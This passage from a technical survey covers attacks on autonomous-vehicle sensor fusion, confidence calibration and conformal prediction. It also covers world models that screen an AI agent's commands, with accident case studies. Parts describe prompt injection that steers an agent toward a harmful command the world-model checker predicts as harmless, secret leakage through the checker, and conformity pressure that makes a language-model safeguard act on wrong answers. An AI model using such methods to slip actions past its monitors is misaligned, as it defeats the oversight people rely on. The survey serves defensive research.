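
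They showed with existing hardware that a spoofer can place such points, but tested the effect on driving in a simulator. Newer LiDARs with random timing or pulse fingerprints should make it harder to keep points inside a chosen region. Software could also check the LiDAR's distance against apparent size, since a car at 15 metres should look about twice as large in the image as the same car at 30. A radar would help more, because it measures distance directly and the attacker would have to forge its signal too.

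### Forging both sensors at once

Two papers from 2026 claim to go further and make both sensors report an object that doesn't exist. Khan, Islam and Hasan, in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, propose using an infrared laser to project a pedestrian-like pattern for the camera and forging LiDAR points at the matching position. They simulated the result by pasting a pedestrian into a recorded image and a cluster of points into recorded LiDAR data. The software reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene.

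In the larger test in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted 400 phantoms 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. They counted an insertion as a success if the software reported the right type of object in the right place with a score above 0.5.

| Phantom | Attempts | Reported as real | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 (83%) | 0.56 |
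| Both | 400 | 342 (85.5%) | 0.66 |

I don't think the 85.5% rate shows that false agreement between sensors defeats fusion, as Khan and Hasan claim. Their detector is PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only algorithm. Khan and Hasan describe it as part of an early-fusion pipeline, but they report no test with forged points and an unaltered image. If that test also gave about 85%, the camera forgery would have contributed nothing. They also took the phantoms from the dataset's training scenes, so the detector may have learned from the same objects. A high rate would then largely show that it recognises recorded cars and pedestrians copied into another scene.

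The physical attack would be much harder than the simulated one, and Khan, Islam and Hasan do not claim that it would work on a road. They point out that car cameras have infrared filters, that a stronger laser can saturate the image instead of drawing a pattern, and that sunlight and dust weaken the projection. They also assume that the attacker can align the two forgeries to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which is more than the width of a pedestrian.

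If an attacker gives every sensor the reading that a real pedestrian would have caused, nothing in the data would expose the forgery. This hardly needs an experiment to confirm, but researchers still need to establish how often an attacker could do it to a moving car.

### From a ghost vehicle to hard braking

A forged object that survives fusion is still just an entry in the car's list of nearby objects. To trace what happens next, Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and developed the *System Error Propagation Graph*. Its nodes stand for physical attacks, errors inside the system, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that the error must meet to reach the next node. These conditions can include the attacker's precision, how many successive frames the error lasts, and how close to the vehicle it appears.

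In their worked example, a spoofer fakes a vehicle ahead to make the victim brake hard. On the direct path, the forged points produce a false detection, the planning software treats it as an obstacle, and the car brakes. That last step requires the fake vehicle to appear very close to the car. A real vehicle less than 5 metres away returns a dense cloud of points, but a spoofer can inject only a limited number within a narrow angle, and newer LiDARs make this even harder. The direct path therefore usually fails.

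The attacker can instead exploit tracking and motion prediction by creating a ghost at medium range and moving it slightly from frame to frame. The tracking software links the detections into one moving object, and can do so even if the forgery fails in some frames. The prediction software then estimates where the object will go. If the ghost drifts from the next lane towards the victim's lane at 1.5 metres per second, the software may predict that it will block the road in about two seconds, so the car brakes immediately, although no ghost ever appeared close to it.

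Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this path more feasible because existing spoofers can produce a ghost that moves and lasts for many frames. This is their expert judgement, not a measured result, since the graph contains no probabilities and their experiments covered other attacks. Fifteen outside specialists reviewed graphs and rated them highly for correctness, but each assessed a paper they had written or knew well. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

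The frustum experiments offer some support, but it isn't independent, because Pajic and Z. Morley Mao co-wrote both that paper and the survey. Pajic reports that a few forged frames were enough to cause dangerous predictions, including a ghost car that accelerates towards the victim. The open-source driving system Baidu Apollo was also vulnerable in simulation. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that Apollo smooths the movement of objects before it makes predictions, and may make none for an object that moves too slowly. Earlier attacks also fooled a prediction network that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. An attack that works on a simple chain of detector, tracker and predictor could therefore fail on a complete system.

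The later stages can also magnify errors other than ghosts. In one test on recorded driving data, the team made the software switch between classifying a nearby vehicle as a car and as a motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and started a new one for the motorcycle. The new history was too short for a prediction, so the system had no forecast for the vehicle. This could happen even if the camera and LiDAR both reported the vehicle's position correctly throughout.

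### Whether more sensors help

Adding a sensor means deciding what to do when the sensors disagree. The table compares four rules for reporting an obstacle, using the detector from the start of this section and assuming independent errors. In the last two columns, an attacker controls one detector.

| Rule | Real obstacles reported | Empty scenes reported | Real obstacles reported, one detector silenced | Empty scenes reported, one detector triggered |
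|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Either of two | 99.8% | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| Both of two | 90.3% | 0.04% | 0% | 2% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.1% | 90.3% | 4% |

With two detectors, the designer has to choose which attack to resist. If either alarm is enough, an attacker who controls one detector can fake an obstacle, and if both are required, the same attacker can hide a real obstacle. Adding a third detector and taking a majority vote resists both attacks reasonably well, in line with the limit of $2s+1$, but an attacker who controls two of the three decides every result.

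These figures assume that the detectors share no source of error, which is rarely true even if one uses light and another radio waves. In two tests, fusion software failed in ways that extra cameras wouldn't have prevented. The software needs all readings to refer to the same moment. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a widely used fusion model called BEVFusion missed a vehicle just 10 metres ahead. The software also places every detected object on a map using the car's estimated position. In the other test, an error of less than a metre in that position shifted all other vehicles together, and the software predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car.

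More sensors help, provided they measure the quantity in question by different physical means and don't depend on a shared clock or position estimate that an attacker can reach. How much they help on real vehicles is largely unknown. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' survey, researchers had evaluated only four against a system with fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan found seven studies of fusion among 48, and note that papers on attacks against one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. Many published success rates for such attacks are probably too high for a car with good fusion, but there is also little evidence that fusion is an effective remedy.

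### Weighting sources by trust

A system can gradually lower the weight it gives a suspicious sensor, whereas a fixed rule treats the sensor like any other until it fails a test. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, 2025) applies the gradual approach to groups of vehicles and other machines that share what they detect. The method estimates the probability that each participant is trustworthy from its behaviour and current observations, and weights its contributions accordingly. In simulations of a smart city, the method greatly reduced the effect of attacks that invented, hid or displaced objects, and it still performed well when there was no attack.

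Pajic describes two ways to apply the weights. If one computer receives all the readings, it can scale each Kalman correction by trust. A simple version divides the sensor's variance $R$ by a trust score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a score of 0.1 raises $R$ from 4 to 40 and lowers the gain from 0.2 to 0.024, so a forged residual of 6 metres moves the estimate by 15 centimetres instead of 1.2 metres. An uncompromised sensor that is wrongly given a low score loses influence in the same way.

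If vehicles exchange finished estimates instead, they can use *covariance intersection*, which merges estimates whose errors may be related in unknown ways:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the variances of the two estimates, $P$ is the variance of the result, and the weight $\omega$ can depend on trust. If both estimates have a variance of 4, the result also has a variance of 4, whereas assuming independence would give 2. The larger variance is sensible because two cars that report the same nonexistent object may both have received it from a third car.

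A system can also switch between whole estimators. Pajic's group built a system for drones that normally relies on motion sensors and switches to a more resilient method when it detects an attack on them. In a test with half-second attacks every two seconds, the drone repeatedly detected the attack and recovered. The backup method is less accurate, but using it is better than rejecting the drone's remaining good sensors.

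The limits on secure estimation also apply to trust scores. If a score depends on agreement with other participants, a corrupted majority will lower the scores of the honest ones. Disagreement is also hard to judge, since a vehicle may fail to report an object because a lorry blocked its view. Pajic's group therefore estimates which areas each participant can observe, and found that forged LiDAR points could corrupt traditional versions of that estimate too. An attacker could also have a hijacked vehicle send accurate reports for weeks, so that its first false report is given full weight.

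## Confidence scores and simulated predictions

When camera software reports "pedestrian, 97%", the planning software that receives the report usually has no access to the image. It treats the report like any other observation, and the percentage is its main indication of how reliable the label is. An attacker who can shift that percentage can change what the vehicle does even if every label stays correct.

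### What a calibrated score promises

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. With $\hat y$ for the predicted label, $y$ for the true one and $z$ for the model's confidence,

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid z = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration describes accuracy over a distribution of cases, so it does not guarantee that any single prediction is correct. For example, a detector that ignores its camera and always reports "no obstacle" with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated if one scene in a hundred contains an obstacle.

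A calibrated model is wrong on about 10 of every 1,000 predictions it makes with 99% confidence. An attacker who finds one of those 10 inputs can present it repeatedly, and the model will be wrong with 99% confidence each time. If these repeats make up 5% of the predictions at that score, average accuracy at that score is still about 94%, even though every repeat is wrong. The score therefore gives no assurance about an input that someone chose because the model gets it wrong.

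Calibration can also fail without an attacker when the mix of cases changes. In the earlier obstacle detector example, where one scene in a hundred contained an obstacle, an alarm meant a 32% chance that one was present. The same alarm means an 84% chance on a building site where one scene in ten contains an obstacle, and a 4.5% chance in an empty depot where one in a thousand does. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists such a change, called label shift, as a possible cause of confident errors. Software can estimate the new mix from unlabelled data and correct the scores, provided each class still looks the way it did in training.

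### Attacks that change only the confidence

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a photograph of a Samoyed with two different perturbations of the same size. A standard classifier labels one version an Eskimo dog at 76% confidence and correctly labels the other a Samoyed, but at 2.3% confidence, which can still be the highest score when there are 1,000 possible labels.

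The usual measure of such damage is the *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) changed ImageNet photographs by at most 2/255 of the range of each pixel value, without changing any predicted label. The calibration error rose from 3.70% to 47.23%, but monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. This attack needs the true labels, but lowering the confidence of every prediction, which does not need them, still raised the error to 25.17%. A third version, which raised the probability of the true label, reduced the error to 1.06%, so an attacker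 can manipulate confidence scores while the calibration error improves.

Training on attacked images limited the worst result at this strength to 13.54%. However, it also made the scores less reliable in ordinary use. The retrained model had an error of 9.03% with no attack, and the same kind of training raised the no-attack error from 3.06% to 20.69% on a set of smaller images.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked a classifier of German traffic signs with black-box access. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 97.2%, but its calibration error rose from 1.9% to 41.9% after a median of about 100 queries per image. Most of the increase came from signs it still classified correctly but with less confidence. When they instead raised all confidence scores, the average reached 99.8%, but the calibration error was only 2.9%. This second attack makes the classifier appear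 certain even when it is wrong, but it barely affects calibration error because only 2.8% of the signs were misclassified and the measure counts every sign equally. A low calibration error under attack is therefore poor evidence of safety.

An attack that lowers a system's confidence also does harm if the system refers uncertain cases to a person. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of software that checks whether a patient's data is sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty for every patient, which would presumably leave doctors to review cases that the software could have handled.

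Combining models is only a partial defense. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of two different networks and tested the combination on images designed to attack one of them. The average confidence still fell from 92% to 71%.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data before it uses the score. One common method takes the features $f(x)$ that the network computes for an input, and measures how far they lie from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

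$$d(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for less in directions in which familiar inputs vary more. The system rejects the input if $d(x)$, the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, exceeds a limit. This works only if unfamiliar inputs produce features unlike those of familiar inputs. A new kind of vehicle may produce the features of an ordinary car, and an attacker who knows the method can search for an image that misleads the classifier while keeping $d(x)$ small.

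Obadinma and colleagues tested this detector and two others. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. On traffic signs, the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.5% against an ordinary black-box attack that changes labels and 74.4% against the version that raises confidence. SpectralDefense, which looks for traces in an image's frequencies, fell from 99.1% to 50.4%. Both detectors scored at least 97.9% against white-box attacks that raised confidence, so the results depend heavily on how the attacker makes the changes.

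These images showed familiar signs with small perturbations, so they are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar objects. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that the attacks also weren't designed to evade the detectors, which often fail once the attacker knows how they work.

### Sets of answers with a stated success rate

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. The developer takes $n$ cases with known answers that the model did not train on, and computes for each a score $s_i$, often one minus the probability that the model gave the true answer. Let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. The set for a new input $x$ is then

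$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - P(y \mid x) \le q\,\}$$

With 99 cases and an $\alpha$ of 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.58, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 42%. The true answer's score in a new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 combined scores, so it is among the 90 smallest 90% of the time.

The argument requires the new case and the earlier ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. An attacker breaks this assumption by lowering the probability assigned to the true answer until that answer drops out of the set. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out that coverage, the share of sets containing the truth, can then fall to nearly zero. Even without an attack, the guarantee holds only on average, as Massena,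 Andéol and colleagues (2025) stress in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. If a fifth of the cases are hard, coverage of 90% can mean 100% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, broke conformal prediction's coverage guarantee with plain text. They calibrated four small open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they showed the models the same questions with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, but it rose slightly when the other models disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer.

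An attacker without the answer key targeted the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident. Coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that a monitor might easily miss.

Hu and Su also tested a published safeguard that acts on its own only when the set contains a single answer, and otherwise asks a person. When the invented conversation turned the models' combined answer from right to wrong, the safeguard acted on the wrong answer in 12% of cases, so it still stopped most of the errors. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it acted on the wrong answer in 71%. That model had been the most confident of all before the other answers appeared.

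A standard correction for changed data gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. It has no effect here because the questions are the same. If the conversation counts as part of the input, the correction would require knowing how often each kind of conversation occurs, which the attacker controls. Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted on its own in 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% without pressure. Most of this drop comes from the attack itself, since the system acted on only 9.2% of questions under pressure with the original calibration, although Hu and Su attribute the drop to recalibration.

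Recalibration is more practical for numerical perturbations because the developer can generate them in advance. Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that attacking the calibration data at a suitable strength keeps coverage close to its target for later attacks across a range of strengths.

### Guarantees for bounded changes

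A stronger approach limits how much any small change to the input can move a score. If a network's design ensures that the score changes by at most $L$ times the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes, then an attacker limited to size $\varepsilon$ can raise the true answer's score by at most $L\varepsilon$. A set that keeps every answer with a score up to $q + L\varepsilon$ therefore still contains the truth 90% of the time under any such attack.

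Massena and colleagues built such sets for ImageNet, with a target coverage of 90% and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. The sets contained 111 of the 1,000 possible labels on average and included the correct label 97.4% of the time. An earlier method, CAS, returned all 1,000 labels, which guarantees that the correct one is included but provides no information. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also reports smaller sets than CAS. Even 111 labels would be of little use to a planner that has to decide whether the object ahead is a person.

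The guarantee also covers only tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a sticker that changes 1,000 of them by half their range has a size of about 16, which is 800 times the limit. The mathematics can also be wrong. Massena and colleagues found an error in a published bound on how far coverage can fall under attack, and a later paper had repeated the error.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to calibration. For each group of predictions with similar confidence, they add the calibration error measured on clean images, a margin for sampling error, and the largest change in confidence that a small perturbation should cause. The sum is meant to be an upper limit on the calibration error under attack. They tested it on 11 medical image tasks. With a standard network, the limit held for 95% to 99% of groups on familiar data. On three sets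 of organ scans whose test images differed from the earlier ones, it held for 57% of groups with random noise and for as few as 23% with deliberate perturbations.

The limit is also loose. On familiar data, it differed from the actual error by 44 to 59 percentage points on average, so predictions made with 90% confidence might be right less than half the time without exceeding the limit. It isn't a strict guarantee either, because the method only estimates how fast confidence can change, and the margin for sampling error doesn't account for labels that an attack flips.

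### Confidence stated in words

When people ask a language model how sure it is, a reply such as "90%" is generated text, like the answer itself, and the model may produce it without calculating the probability that the answer is right. Any passage in the model's context can influence both the answer and the stated confidence, as the false passage about a New Zealand law did with GPT-4o.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested stated confidence in models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The models were generally poorly calibrated before any attack because they were overconfident. One method of asking for confidence, designed to improve calibration, made them far less overconfident, but under attack their answers and stated confidence changed more with this method than with the others. Good calibration on ordinary questions therefore did not indicate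 robustness, as with image classifiers. The language models tested are old, and current ones may state their confidence better. Hu and Su mention that conformal coverage also collapsed when they used stated confidence, but they don't report those results because nobody could reproduce them from the released data.

### Consulting a world model before acting

A *world model* predicts what an agent will observe if it takes a certain action. From the observations and actions so far, including the action under consideration, the model $\mathcal{M}$ computes

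$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

The agent can inspect the predicted result and carry out the action only if the result looks harmless. Liu and colleagues name two properties this check relies on. *State integrity* means the world model's representation of the current world matches the real one, and *dynamics fidelity* means its predictions obey physical, temporal and causal constraints. In their example, a sticker near a glass door corrupts a robot's view, and the world model predicts three seconds of unobstructed movement. State integrity has failed, although the prediction would be right if the door weren't there. If the model registered the door but underestimated how far the robot slides on a wet floor, dynamics fidelity would have failed.

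*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A clean-up command deletes a folder called "bin" inside a project, and reads the project's location from a variable. The world model assumes that the variable is set, as it is on GitHub's build machines. On the agent's machine the variable is empty, so the command deletes the contents of the system's "bin" folder, which holds essential programs.

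In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls some of the agent's input and can get it to consider a certain command, for instance through prompt injection. The attacker needs a harmful command whose predicted result is harmless. To test how easily predictions fail, Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven weaknesses. They compared the real results with the predictions of Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). A program's exit code is the number it returns to report success or failure.

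| What makes the script hard to predict | Qwen: exit code right | Qwen: output right | CWM: exit code right | CWM: output right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles a familiar program but differs | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Comments contain instructions to the model | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance or the order of events | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Recently changed commands | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
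| Network, devices or current time | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

The paper's headline attack success rate of up to 95% corresponds to the 5% in the Qwen column. It is the share of wrong predictions in the worst category, and a prediction counted as wrong if the output differed in any detail, such as the exact time. Imgrund and colleagues didn't measure how often a steered prediction led an agent to take a harmful action. They published no complete attack and know of no publicly available agent that relies on a world model.

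The exit-code predictions are more worrying than they look, because 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally, so a program that always predicted success would be right 87% of the time. Qwen did only slightly better than that, and CWM did worse, though its prompt was written for Qwen. Qwen gave the right exit code for about 41 of the 88 scripts that ended in an error or ran out of time or memory, which are the cases a safety check is meant to catch. In a longer test, both models underestimated running times in 95% of cases, and CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, although 21% didn't finish within an hour.

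Imgrund and colleagues consider some of these weaknesses fundamental, because no program can predict the running time of every other program. They recommend handling this by having the agent stop any command that exceeds a time limit, although an interrupted command may leave files half changed. The order of events is harder to control. When three processes raced to write one letter each, Qwen predicted XYZ, but the real result was YXZ. An attacker could write a script that does harm only when its processes run in an order the model doesn't predict. Running the prediction several times would help if the model varied the order realistically, but Qwen kept predicting the order in which the processes appeared in the script.

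A world model can also leak secrets. It keeps the whole session history in its context, which may still include a temporary password that the user has deleted from the machine. Prompt injection might get the model to include the password in a prediction. An attacker who can't see the predictions could submit commands that look harmless only if a guess about the password is correct, and watch which ones the agent runs. Each command reveals at most one bit, so recovering a random 128-bit key would take at least 128 commands. Imgrund and colleagues argue that this leak is possible but did not test it.

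### Whether to simulate first

Simulating an action before taking it is useful because some actions are irreversible, and predicting the result takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake can do. Real test environments can be expensive and slow to reset, while one world model can imitate many of them. Even an imperfect check stops some errors. However, Liu and colleagues warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action appear certified. An attacker then only has to fool the checker, which relies on its inputs, its learned physics and its interpretation of the rules.

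Screening an agent's actions with a world model can reduce harm if it adds to another check, but increase harm if the model's approval replaces that check. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful commands and a human reviewer stops nine, so one gets through. If a world model first rejects five and the reviewer stops the same share of the rest, half a command gets through on average. If the world model's approval replaces the review, five get through. Even a world model that can only reject actions may leak secrets, run up costs or block useful work.

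Terminal commands can often be tested in a better simulator, a disposable copy of the machine. Imgrund and colleagues used such a sandbox to find out what their scripts did. A copy can also mislead if its settings differ from the original's. It would have missed the empty variable, for example, if that variable was set in the copy. A robot can't test a movement in a copy of somebody's kitchen, so a learned simulator is more useful to it, but the simulator's errors are also harder to find. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* therefore proposes that deployers should first validate a system's learned environment for the intended use, with evidence from the real world. Without this validation, an error in one simulator can spread to every system that developers train or certify in it.

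## When an uncertain estimate is enough to act on

A car that estimates a 15% probability of an obstacle ahead should brake, even though the road is probably clear, because hitting something is much worse than stopping for nothing. The probability at which a system should act depends on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to react to a false one.

Let $p$ be the probability of an obstacle, $C_n$ the cost of a needless stop and $C_m$ the cost of a missed obstacle. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_n$, because the stop is needless only if the road is clear. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Braking is therefore the better choice when

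$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_n}{C_n + C_m}$$

If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, this *action threshold* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The 15% belief in an obstacle after two alarms, with a 5% chance that someone had spoofed both, is about 150 times the threshold. The car should ignore those alarms only if a needless stop is more than 176 times as bad as assumed here.

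### Why doubting a reading doesn't cancel it

If the car treats every alarm from its detector as uninformative, its estimated probability of an obstacle returns to 1%, the share of scenes that contain one. That is still ten times the threshold for stopping, so with these figures the car has to stop whether or not it relies on the alarm.

It can drive at all only because a working detector is usually silent, and silence lowers the belief to 0.05%. Doubt undermines this too. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker has silenced the detector, it stays silent on 9.75% of scenes with an obstacle instead of 5%, and the belief after silence becomes

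$$\frac{0.0975 \times 0.01}{0.0975 \times 0.01 + 0.981 \times 0.99} \approx 0.10\%$$

That is almost exactly the threshold, so moving would be hard to justify. Adding a second detector that the attacker can't reach would lower the estimated probability to about 0.005% when neither detector reports anything.

A cautious rule therefore lets an attacker stop the car by raising its estimated probability of an obstacle above 0.1%. Researchers stopped a Tesla in the middle of the road by briefly flashing a stop sign in an advertisement. A higher threshold would make such attacks harder, but the car would then fail to brake for more real obstacles. Of every 100 double alarms that justify a 15% estimate, 15 are real. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and an ignored obstacle as 1,000, braking for all 100 alarms does 85 units of harm and ignoring them all does 15,000.

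The car has a middle option if it can also slow down and look again. Suppose that slowing down always adds a loss of 0.1 and reduces the loss from an obstacle from 1,000 to 200. Slowing down is then the best option when the probability of an obstacle is between about 0.01% and 0.45%, and hard braking is best above that. A car that allows for error when its detector reports nothing would drive slowly instead of stopping. Ma and colleagues observe that robots often miss this option when their modules don't pass on their uncertainty.

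### Uber, 2018

Accidents without an attacker show how such rules fail in practice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
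|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
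| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked her until the impact. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The more serious failure was that each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted where she would go. It treated an unknown object as stationary and, in theory, expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. Even without knowing what she was, the software could have used a few successive positions to detect something moving sideways towards the car's lane. The car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, and could have stopped by braking at 4 m/s², well below its limit of 7 m/s².

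The software's braking rule made matters worse. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than that limit, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software did not brake at all for one second. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

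A rough calculation suggests that the one-second delay mattered less than Uber's limit on how abruptly braking could build up. Full braking at 7 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. Under Uber's limit, the car would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph. With 1.2 seconds left, it was too late for anything but an emergency stop, which the software wasn't allowed to make.

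Uber's only possible defense of the rule was that the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to brake in an emergency. A watchful operator makes a missed obstacle less dangerous, which justifies a higher threshold. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The car had a camera facing her, but Uber rarely checked what operators were doing, and the software depended on her to brake without any evidence that she was paying attention.

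### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. He warns readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible.

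The engineering firm Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), but this is true only of the first part of the event. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predictions were consistent with her and the Nissan colliding, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. After the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the robotaxi sent its braking command half a second later.

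The Cruise robotaxi braked because an unidentified object in the road might be a person. The cautious rule worked as intended, though late. The car's body then blocked the LiDAR's view of the pedestrian, and the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The robotaxi was supposed to pull over after a side collision, and it began to do so about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that it also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

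The car's perception was poor, but its interpretation of the impact and its rule for moving off caused the additional harm. If moving with somebody under the car is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the car may move only when the probability of a person being there is below 0.1%. No reasonable estimate could have been that low two seconds after an emergency stop for a possible person. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see what had happened, but the car was already moving. It stopped only when its software detected a wheel slipping, and might otherwise have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet.

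Cruise's earlier record offered little warning. This was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that, with no other information, a system that has run for some period without failures has about even odds of running equally long again without one. Cruise's record also contained no evidence about what the car would do after running somebody over.

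### The Boeing 737 MAX and Waymo's school buses

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and involved no AI. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to stalling. The software took the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. In the first crash, that sensor was badly calibrated and read about 21 degrees too high. Comparing it with the other sensor would have exposed the error.

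The software could then repeat the error, pushing the nose down again each time the pilots corrected the aircraft. Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation within seconds, so it greatly underestimated the harm one could do. The threshold for activation was too low given that harm. The redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once per event. Uber had made the opposite mistake by making it too hard for the car to brake, but both companies relied on a person to correct the software's mistakes.

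In October 2025, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Waymo robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Some of the cars reportedly slowed or stopped, then drove on when they should have waited. In those cases the software had probably detected the bus, so the fault would lie in its estimate of whether children might still cross, or in its rule for moving off.

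### When the page changes before the click

A belief that was good enough to act on when a system formed it can be out of date by the time the system acts. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. For example, a browser agent might take a screenshot, spend ten seconds choosing its next step, and then click. If relevant changes to the page happen at random moments, once a minute on average, the chance of one during those ten seconds is $1 - e^{-10/60}$, or about 15%.

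Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes homepage. An agent decides to click on the page's normal reading area. While it is deciding, an advertisement loads on top, and the click lands on the advertisement. Write $s_c$ for the page's state when the agent checks it, $s_u$ for its state when the agent acts, and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ for the thing that action $a$ affects in state $s$. The action goes wrong when

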